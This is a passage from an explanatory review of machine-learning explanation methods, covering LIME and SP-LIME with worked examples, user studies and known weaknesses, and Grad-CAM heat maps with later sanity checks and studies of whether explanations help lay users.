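The argument assumes that users can recognize bad reasoning. Ribeiro said in an interview for Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME* that text and images suit the method because people have strong intuitions about them. He did not know how much it would help with genome data, about which people may have no such intuitions.

### How LIME explains a prediction

To explain one prediction, the program takes these steps:

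1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognize. For a text these are words. For a photograph they are "superpixels", patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The classifier itself may work with something much less readable, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random words or turning random patches grey. Record each copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every component that is still there.
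3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Select at most K components and fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities. This model consists of a constant plus one number for each selected component, which it adds when the component is present.

The numbers in the linear model are the explanation, and the program usually draws them as a bar chart or as highlighting on the text or photograph. The weight of each copy z in step 4 is:

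π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, D is a measure of distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the original. The program then looks for the linear model g that makes this sum over all the copies as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, z′ is the copy's row of ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate of f(z). Squaring penalizes large errors heavily, and the weights make an error on a close copy count more than the same error on a distant one. Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty for complexity, which for texts and photographs is infinite for any explanation with more than K components and zero otherwise. Testing every set of K components would take too long, so the program selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets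 most coefficients to zero, and then fits the linear model to those components.

In an invented example small enough to solve by hand, a classifier gives the two-word film review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. Removing words allows only four copies, counting the original and the empty text, and each removed word halves a copy's weight here.

| Text | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Weight | Linear model's estimate |
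|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (no words) | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The best linear model outputs 0.2, plus 0.4 if "not" is present, plus 0.1 if "bad" is present. Its weighted squared error is 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.09, the smallest possible for any choice of the three numbers. Its error is only 0.1 on the original review but 0.4 on the empty text, which has the smallest weight. With K = 1, the explanation would contain only "not".

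The word "bad" counts in favour of "positive" here because deleting it from "not bad" halves the probability of "positive". This local explanation applies only to this review and others very like it. The classifier does not treat "bad" as praise in general, since it gives the word on its own a 0.1 probability of being "positive".

Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* describes a real case in which a decision tree gave the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. In copies of the comment with words removed, the probability stayed at 0.99 whenever "channel!" was present and fell to 0.17 whenever it was missing, so LIME gave that word all the weight. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", removing words never changed the prediction, so every weight was zero. These weights were accurate, but a user would have learned little from them about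 why the comment was not marked as spam.

For photographs, LIME resembles Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test, but it hides random combinations of irregular patches instead of one square. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on Google's Inception network with a picture of a dog that appeared to be playing an acoustic guitar. The network's top prediction was "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that he still trusted the model despite this mistake because its reasons were sensible. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* includes another example, a picture of a tree frog to which the network also gave some probability of being a "pool table". The explanation highlighted the frog's eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls on green cloth.

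In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction by the Inception network, because it had to run the network on so many altered photographs. Explaining a prediction by a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, took less than three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 altered copies of the input.

### Choosing which predictions to explain

One sensible explanation is not enough to justify trusting a whole model. A user would have to read several, and if the program picked them at random, many might repeat the same point. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which chooses a varied set. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The program explains every available prediction and gives each component j an importance:

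I_j = √(Σ |W_ij|)

W_ij is the weight of component j in the explanation of prediction i, and the sum runs over all the predictions. The program then picks predictions one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance from components the user has not yet seen.

Suppose LIME has explained four emails and given every word in the explanations a weight of 1. The first explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", the second "Posting", "Host" and "Re", the third "Posting" and "Re", and the fourth "Bible" and "church". "Posting" occurs three times, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. "Host" and "Re" have an importance of 1.41 each, and "Bible" and "church" have 1 each. If the program can pick two emails, it picks the second first, because its words have a total importance of 1.73 + 1.41 + 1.41 = 4.55. It then picks the fourth, even though its words are less important, because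 the explanations of the first and third emails contain no new words.

Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, but picking one item at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The procedure needs components that recur across inputs, as words do. A patch of one photograph has no exact counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of photographs to later work.

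### Tests with simulated users

Before recruiting people, Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether the explanations were faithful. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words from each product review, so they knew which words had determined each prediction. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words.

They then simulated users deciding which predictions to trust. They labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated users had to guess from the explanation alone whether the prediction would change. The score combined the share of trustworthy predictions that users accepted with the share of accepted predictions that were trustworthy, and 100 was perfect. LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 across four kinds of classifier and two sets of reviews. A simpler method, which kept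 removing the most influential word until the prediction changed, scored between 45.0 and 58.1. Another method, based on how fast the output changes with each feature, scored between 81.7 and 94.3.

The simulated users recognized every untrustworthy word they saw, which real people can't be expected to do. These scores measure how much useful information the explanations contained. Whether anyone could use that information had to be tested in the experiments with people.

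### Lay users and the newsgroup classifier

The first of these experiments used 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of messages from online discussion groups that researchers often use to test text classifiers. A support vector machine, a type of classifier older than modern deep learning, had to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It got 94.0% of the held-out messages right.

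LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from email headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Names caused the same problem. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the name Keith appeared in 12% of the atheism messages, while nobody called Keith had posted to the Christian group. The held-out messages came from the same discussions, so these accidental patterns raised the accuracy score on them too.

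Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to estimate how well the classifier would do on other text. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words from the messages.

| Training messages | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did little better than chance on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw six messages, with up to six words of explanation from each classifier side by side. They chose the better classifier 89% of the time, according to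 Ribeiro's interview with Data Skeptic. Most said they decided based on which classifier used more meaningful words.

Most workers also chose correctly with explanations from the simpler word-removal method, though LIME did better, and people did better still when SP-LIME had picked the messages. The experiment had no group that read the messages without explanations, so it does not measure how much the explanations added to people's own reading. Ribeiro and colleagues partly address this by citing an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing what was wrong with the data.

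### Removing the misleading words

A second experiment tested whether lay users could repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten messages, each explained by ten words, and clicked on the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had clicked on. Five new workers then examined each of the ten resulting classifiers and removed more words, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. None of the workers knew about the web pages that the researchers used to measure progress.

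Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that accuracy on those pages rose from 57% to about 72%. That is slightly better than the 69% he had reached by cleaning the messages himself without LIME. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds for each classifier took just under eleven minutes. Workers removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the messages and 157 when the messages were chosen at random, and the classifiers were more accurate with SP-LIME. Workers in later rounds often made up for poor choices in the first.

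This experiment is the best evidence in the paper that an explanation can be useful. It measured accuracy on new data, not opinions of the explanations, and the people who achieved the result had no training in machine learning. But the task suited LIME, because the faults were individual words, LIME's explanations consist of individual words, and anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. A fault in how a classifier combines words would be harder to see in a list and to remove by clicking.

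### Huskies and wolves

The third experiment used photographs and more knowledgeable participants. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and took the image features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the image showed snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

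The participants were 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and related fields. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked whether the participants trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three independent readers judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

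| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, participants guessed that the classifier relied on various features, such as the wolf's eyes or the husky's nose. Afterwards, nearly all of them named the snow, and most of those who had trusted the classifier no longer did. The explanations lowered trust in an untrustworthy model, which Jacovi and colleagues later said a good explanation should do.

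The design leaves some doubt about how much of the change was due to LIME, because the same people answered the same questions twice and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations. Some may have spotted the snow on a second look, or guessed from the repeated question that something was wrong. This seems unlikely to account for the whole rise from 12 to 25, but it could account for part of it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

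The test also included no good classifier, so a participant who became suspicious of every model after seeing an explanation would have looked perceptive. The newsgroup test is less open to this objection because people had to choose between a worse model and a better one. When Data Skeptic asked Ribeiro whether trust can be measured, he said his team had built models they knew to be untrustworthy and checked whether people noticed. He did not know how to measure whether people trust a model that deserves it, except by seeing whether they would use it or pay for it. Other researchers have since tested LIME charts on non-experts judging loan decisions.

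### When a linear model does not fit

An explanation can be easy to read and still misdescribe the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues gave two possible causes. First, the components may be unable to represent the real reason. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of patches will reveal this, since the tint is everywhere. Second, the classifier's behaviour may be too irregular for a linear model, even close to the input. In the "not bad" example, the effect of each word depends on whether the other is there, which no linear model can represent. The program can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing this figure to the user. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that a program could then warn people when not to rely on its explanation.

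The fit is sometimes poor. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that linear explanations of a model trained on the California Housing data had a fidelity of only 0.297, where 1 is a perfect fit. Replacing the linear model with a neural decision tree, which combines a tree of yes-or-no questions with a neural network, raised fidelity to 0.960. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also uses a model that can follow curves, and finds smaller errors than LIME's on every dataset it tests. But both replacements give a user more to take in than a list of words with weights. Experiments with people would be needed to find out whether lay users could do with them what the Mechanical Turk workers did, because fidelity scores don't measure this.

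Even a good fit depends on which altered copies the program counts as close. In the "not bad" example, the word "bad" had a weight of +0.1. If the program used a very large σ, treating all four copies as equally close, the best linear model would give "bad" a weight of −0.05. The sign changes even though the classifier and the review stay the same. Molnar shows a similar reversal for a model with one numerical feature, and calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME. For data in tables, the standard software sets σ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar can find no justification for the 0.75. He advises trying several settings and checking whether the explanations make sense, which he admits is unsatisfying. A user who keeps the explanation that makes most sense may be choosing the one that agrees with what they already believed.

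The altered copies may also be unrealistic. With tables, the software varies each column separately, ignoring how the columns are related. It could produce a 25-year-old applicant with forty years of work experience, and the classifier's prediction for this impossible person would affect the explanation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists this among LIME's limitations, and adds that LIME has difficulty finding the locally important features when a model follows different rules in different regions of the data.

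### Different explanations from repeated runs

Because LIME chooses the altered copies at random, two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) tested this on a classifier for breast cancer data. It ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 altered copies each time, and asked for the five most important features. Only three features came up consistently, and the others varied between runs. A doctor who ran LIME once could not tell which of the five features were the consistent ones.

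*GLIME* (2023) found that LIME was more stable without the weights, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected them to make it fairly robust to this kind of noise. The difference was greatest when σ was small, presumably because only a few copies then have much influence on the result. Removing the weights would still be a poor solution, because they make the explanation local. *GLIME* changes how the program samples and weights the copies, and needs fewer copies to reach the same stability.

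The simplest remedy is to use more copies. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) criticizes earlier research on text classifiers for using only 500, which made LIME look much less stable than it is. *S-LIME* automatically determines how many copies a given case needs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) checks stability by running LIME several times under the same conditions and measuring how far the explanations agree. Another proposal replaces the random copies with real cases from the training data. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), this gives the same explanation every time, but it can describe the classifier badly where few training cases are nearby.

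Stability is therefore useful only together with fidelity. The linear explanations that fitted the housing model so poorly came from a method with stability scores close to a perfect 1. A user who checked them by running the program again would have seen similar, equally inaccurate explanations and been reassured. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* presents slightly lower stability as an advantage, because more varied explanations are more likely to include a faithful one, but this is little help to a user who sees only one of them. Knab and colleagues sort the many versions of LIME by which of five problems they address: locality, fidelity, readability, stability and speed. They warn that solving one problem can make another worse, as when making the results more stable slows the program down.

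### Hiding a biased model

All these faults can arise by accident. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME. Ribeiro had suggested to Data Skeptic that explanations could help people detect such bias. He said that racism is hard to define for a computer, but that people would recognize it in the reasons for an arrest.

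LIME's explanations can be misleading because its altered copies differ so much from real records that another classifier can learn to tell the two apart. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real records but used a harmless feature whenever the input looked artificial. LIME's explanation is based on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, so it describes the harmless behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues later used the same idea against feature visualization.

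They tested this on three datasets, which covered reoffending, crime rates and credit. The hidden classifiers decided entirely by race or by gender. In nearly every test case, LIME ranked the harmless feature first, and race or gender appeared lower in the list about as often as features that had no effect. Changing the kernel width did not fix this. The disguise also worked, though less completely, against SHAP, a related method that uses rules from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

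Such a disguise is a risk for regulators and customers, who can only send inputs to a model that someone else controls. For them, an explanation that doesn't show the model using race is weak evidence of fairness. An explanation that does show it is more informative, since a company would have no reason to fake it. Developers who use LIME to find faults in their own models don't face this risk.

There are partial defences. The disguise works only if the model can tell real inputs from altered ones, and when the detecting classifier was not accurate enough, race reappeared in the explanations, so more realistic altered inputs should make cheating harder. Slack and colleagues also found that models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, which suggests using both. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the reoffending experiment and tested several combinations of the two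 methods. Some detected the bias substantially better than the original methods, although a company that expected a combined check could presumably try to design a model to pass it.

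## Grad-CAM: heat maps for image classifiers

The purpose of an explanation may depend on how the model compares with people, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages. When AI is much weaker than people, as it was in 2016 at answering questions about photographs, explanations help researchers find out how it fails. When it is about as good as people, as at sorting photographs into familiar classes, explanations should give users appropriate trust in it. When it is much stronger, as at chess or Go, explanations could teach people to make better decisions.

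Hohman and colleagues also listed teaching as a reason for visualization, but they meant teaching people about neural networks, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues mean teaching people to do the task. The stage depends on the user as well as the model. A network that recognizes dog breeds may do better than most people but worse than a breeder, so the same explanation might have to teach most users and help a breeder find the network's mistakes.

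Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, explains single predictions with a heat map. It needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass through the network, so it is much faster than LIME or the occlusion test, but it requires access to the network's internals. The experiments in *Grad-CAM* concern the first two aims, finding failures and building trust.

### From gradients to a heat map

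The method works on convolutional networks and uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Units in this layer respond to things like parts of objects, and each feature map still records where in the photograph the response occurred. The layers that follow usually lose this information about position. To explain a class such as "cat", a program takes these steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and note the score y for "cat", before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
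2. Work backwards from the score to the last convolutional layer. For each activation there, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that activation increased slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all the positions in a feature map. This gives each feature map k a single weight, α_k.
4. Multiply every feature map by its weight and add the results together, position by position.
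5. Replace negative values with zero, then stretch the result over the photograph as colours.

In symbols, where A_k(i, j) is the activation of feature map k at position (i, j) and Z is the number of positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heat map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

The first sum runs over positions and the second over feature maps. For example, suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions. If the gradients of the "cat" score are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 in the first map and −0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 in the second, the weights are 0.5 and −0.2.

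| Position | First map | Second map | Weighted sum for "cat" | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 5 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1.0 | 0 |

The heat map for "cat" covers the left side of the photograph. The heat map for "dog" uses the same activations with different weights. If those weights were −0.1 and 0.4, the results would be 0, 1.2, 0.2 and 2.0, and the heat map would cover mainly the right side.

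Step 5 removes negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this step by drawing a box around the highlighted region and comparing it with the object's true position. The boxes were wrong for 59.65% of photographs with the step and 74.98% without it. Step 3 gives each feature map the same weight everywhere, so the heat map can highlight a place where the feature was active but had little influence on the score.

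An earlier method by Zhou and colleagues, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), produces the same heat map as Grad-CAM up to a constant factor, but only for networks that average each of the last feature maps and compute the class scores directly from these averages. Developers had to rebuild and retrain any other network before they could use CAM. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, rebuilding raised the classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM works on the original network, so it does not reduce accuracy.

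The score y can also be for something other than a class, such as an answer to a question. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to a model that answers questions about photographs, and asked it for the colour of a fire hydrant that was partly red and partly yellow. The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map of the regions that count against an answer. Miller found that people want an explanation to tell them why one thing happened instead of another, and these maps go some way towards that.

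### Pictures that are specific to a class and detailed

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a picture that was both class-specific and detailed. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the picture for "cat" should show only the cat and reveal which of its features mattered. Grad-CAM is class-specific, but its maps are too coarse to show those features. The last feature maps of VGG-16 have 14 × 14 positions, so each position covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Such a map can show that the network used the cat, but not why it predicted "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat.

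Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* introduced, has the opposite strengths. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, but sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back. This is meant to keep pixels that activate units and drop pixels that suppress them. The pictures are sharp enough to show whiskers and fur, but those for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same.

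Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel, after enlarging the heat map to the size of the photograph. Wherever the heat map for "cat" is zero, the product is zero, so the dog disappears. The result is a detailed picture of the cat, including the stripes, pointed ears and eyes that distinguish a tiger cat.

### Naming the class and choosing the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether people could tell which class a visualization was meant to explain. They took photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes and made separate visualizations for each class, using Guided Backpropagation, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, and the product of each with a Grad-CAM map. They then asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers which of the two classes each visualization showed, and collected nine answers for each of the 360 visualizations.

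| Method | Correct answers on its own | Correct answers multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% | 60.37% |

Grad-CAM clearly made the pictures more class-specific. Guessing between two classes, though, would be right about half the time, so at 61% accuracy people still could not identify many of the pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues thought Guided Backpropagation produced more attractive pictures than deconvolution, although people identified fewer of them correctly.

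The second study, on trust, compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, which is less accurate (69.20 against 79.09 on a standard measure). The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers the predicted class with a visualization from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable. Answers ran from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

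Workers therefore preferred the better network even though both had given the same answer, but Guided Backpropagation alone had already produced most of that preference. Appropriate trust also requires rejecting wrong answers, and the study could not show whether the pictures help people do that, because both networks were right every time. A developer choosing between VGG-16 and AlexNet would not need the pictures, because the accuracy scores already favour VGG-16. They would be more useful where the worse model has the higher accuracy score, as with LIME's newsgroup classifiers.

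To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heat maps with occlusion maps like Zeiler and Fergus's. They measured how similar the two maps' rankings of regions were across 2,510 photographs, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, though all four scores are low. Agreement was higher for the model that answers questions, at 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation.

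Another test by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how easily a viewer could misread a heat map. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, almost imperceptibly, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer", the dog's breed, and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, although the network gave both classes probabilities of practically zero. The researchers presented this as robustness. It also means that a sensible heat map for a class is not evidence that the network gave the class a high probability.

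### A classifier that relied on gender

The best evidence in *Grad-CAM* that heat maps help find a model's failures comes from a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. They used the top 250 photographs that an image search engine returned for each word. The classifier did well on other photographs from the search engine, but was right only 82% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

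Heat maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses. It had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers checked the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. In the example photographs, the new network relied on a white coat and stethoscope to recognize a doctor, and on short sleeves to recognize a nurse.

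This resembles the repair that Mechanical Turk workers made to the newsgroup classifier with LIME. However, the researchers did not include a comparison group of developers who looked for the fault without heat maps. A developer who read the mistakes on the balanced test set might have noticed that they were mostly female doctors and male nurses. Building a balanced test set also requires someone to suspect beforehand that gender affects the predictions. Selvaraju and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

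### Heat maps from networks with random weights

A heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks right even if the network did not use the dog to classify the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on how a map looks. In the first, the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working from the last layer back to the first, and made new maps at each stage. The randomization took 17 steps for the largest network, a version of Inception trained on ImageNet. A fully randomized network has learned nothing, so if its maps match the original ones, the originals cannot have shown what the trained network had learned.

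The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network was randomized, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of it was random. Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while the photograph fades in from a blank image, still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had become random. The signs of the scores had changed, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it, but someone looking at the picture might not notice.

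In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, though it could only guess on new images. Maps from plain gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke into more separate pieces. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could mistake for a sensible explanation. They argued that a method that gives the same maps after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

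"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the methods that failed its tests to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no neural network, yet its output looks very similar to some of the maps those methods produce. People who see the outline of a bird next to the word "bird" may accept it as an explanation because it fits what they expected.

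This result weakens the human studies in *Grad-CAM*, because both used Guided Grad-CAM rather than plain Grad-CAM maps. The fine detail that people saw, such as stripes and ears, may have come mostly from the photograph. In the trust study, workers preferred VGG-16 even when they saw only Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map that ignores the weights may still depend on the network's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. AlexNet and VGG-16 have different architectures, so workers may have been responding to that difference rather than to anything the networks had learned.

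Grad-CAM passed the tests, but less clearly on one of the several measures of similarity that Adebayo and colleagues used. On that measure, which compares the visual structure of two images, its maps stayed as similar as those of the two methods that failed. Even a program that drew random dots each time would pass, because its pictures would always change. The tests can therefore show that a method is unsuitable for explaining a trained network, but not that its maps are correct.

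Later papers have disputed even the failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed the tests on these images. Like plain gradient maps, its maps highlighted the object that determined the answer and differed from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer either method over the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees with Adebayo and colleagues that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to random weights. But it also found that results depended on how the experimenter randomized the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based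 Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the practice of starting the randomization from the last layer. Adebayo and colleagues had hoped their paper would lead to stricter testing, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Predicting what a model will answer

If a heat map helps people understand a model, they should be better at predicting what the model will do. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), including Devi Parikh, one of Grad-CAM's designers, tested this with a model that answers questions about photographs. The model had predictable quirks. When asked whether it was raining, it tended to answer "no" whatever the photograph showed, and when asked for the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour of the scene.

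The study involved 280 Mechanical Turk workers. Each saw one question with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During practice, some received feedback after each guess showing what the model had done. On the test, workers who had received feedback correctly predicted success or failure about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had not. For exact answers, the figures were 51% and 21%.

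Explanations made no statistically significant difference compared with the same conditions without them. The researchers tried Grad-CAM maps, maps of the model's built-in attention mechanism, and bar charts of the model's confidence. They showed these with and without feedback, and in one version showed them only during practice. While trying out the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

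The maps did contain relevant information. A small neural network that predicted the model's failures from the question and ordinary image features was right 65% of the time, and one that used Grad-CAM maps instead of the image features was right 73% of the time. People apparently could not extract this information by eye, at least not after 50 examples. Selvaraju and colleagues had given answering questions about photographs as an example of a task where AI is weaker than people and explanations should reveal its failures. But they intended those explanations for researchers, and the participants here were lay users.

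Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only photographs that a classifier had mislabeled. Workers saw the photograph and its correct label, and had to pick from five options the wrong label that the classifier had given. The other four options were random ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five heat maps or masks from three methods, including Grad-CAM.

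Workers did worse with the maps. In the first experiment they were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Many people had taken part in both conditions, so Shen and Huang repeated the experiment with two separate groups and 200 new photographs. This time workers were right 63% of the time with maps and 73% without. The two experiments together involved 150 workers.

Accuracy fell mainly for two kinds of mistake. In the second experiment, it fell from 84% to 66% where the classifier had confused things that look alike, and from 59% to 41% where it had relied on the setting, as when it labeled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. For photographs where it had used only part of an object or had chosen a different object, scores were slightly higher with maps, but the differences could have been due to chance. A map can help viewers by singling out one object among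 several, but highlighting an object does not show which similar-looking class the network chose.

Workers always saw all the maps together, and one may have interfered with another, so the result does not show that Grad-CAM alone is harmful. The random options also made the task easy to do without understanding the network. A worker could choose the option that looked most like the photograph, and five extra images may have distracted people from doing so. Shen and Huang suggest other possible reasons, including that the methods may work badly on the photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

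### Deciding whether an answer is right

Users more often have to decide whether to accept a network's answer than to predict it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay participants this task in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw a photograph, the network's answer and its confidence, and had to say whether the answer was correct. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heat map of the network's prediction, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the answer. Another group saw a map from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using the network. Instead of a map, the last group saw the three training photographs from the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the new one.

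Half the participants judged ordinary ImageNet photographs and half judged dog breeds. The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial examples, which it also misclassified.

| What participants saw besides the answer | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
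| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and map of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference on ImageNet, and the small drop on dog breeds could have been due to chance. People did about as well with a map that did not depend on the network, which suggests that they learned little about the network from Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues explain that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the answer is right or wrong. Similar photographs can expose a mistake, as in their example of a bee-eater that the network labels "lorikeet". The three photographs show lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks.

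The results look better for heat maps when the mixture of photographs is realistic. Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the others by how often they occur in ImageNet. A program that accepted every answer above a certain confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and the best group with heat maps reached 88.77%. The maps seem to have helped with everyday objects. On dog breeds, with the same weighting, the program was right 81.14% of the time. People with heat maps and people who saw only the confidence score both did worse than that, while the group shown similar photographs did slightly better, at 82.88%.

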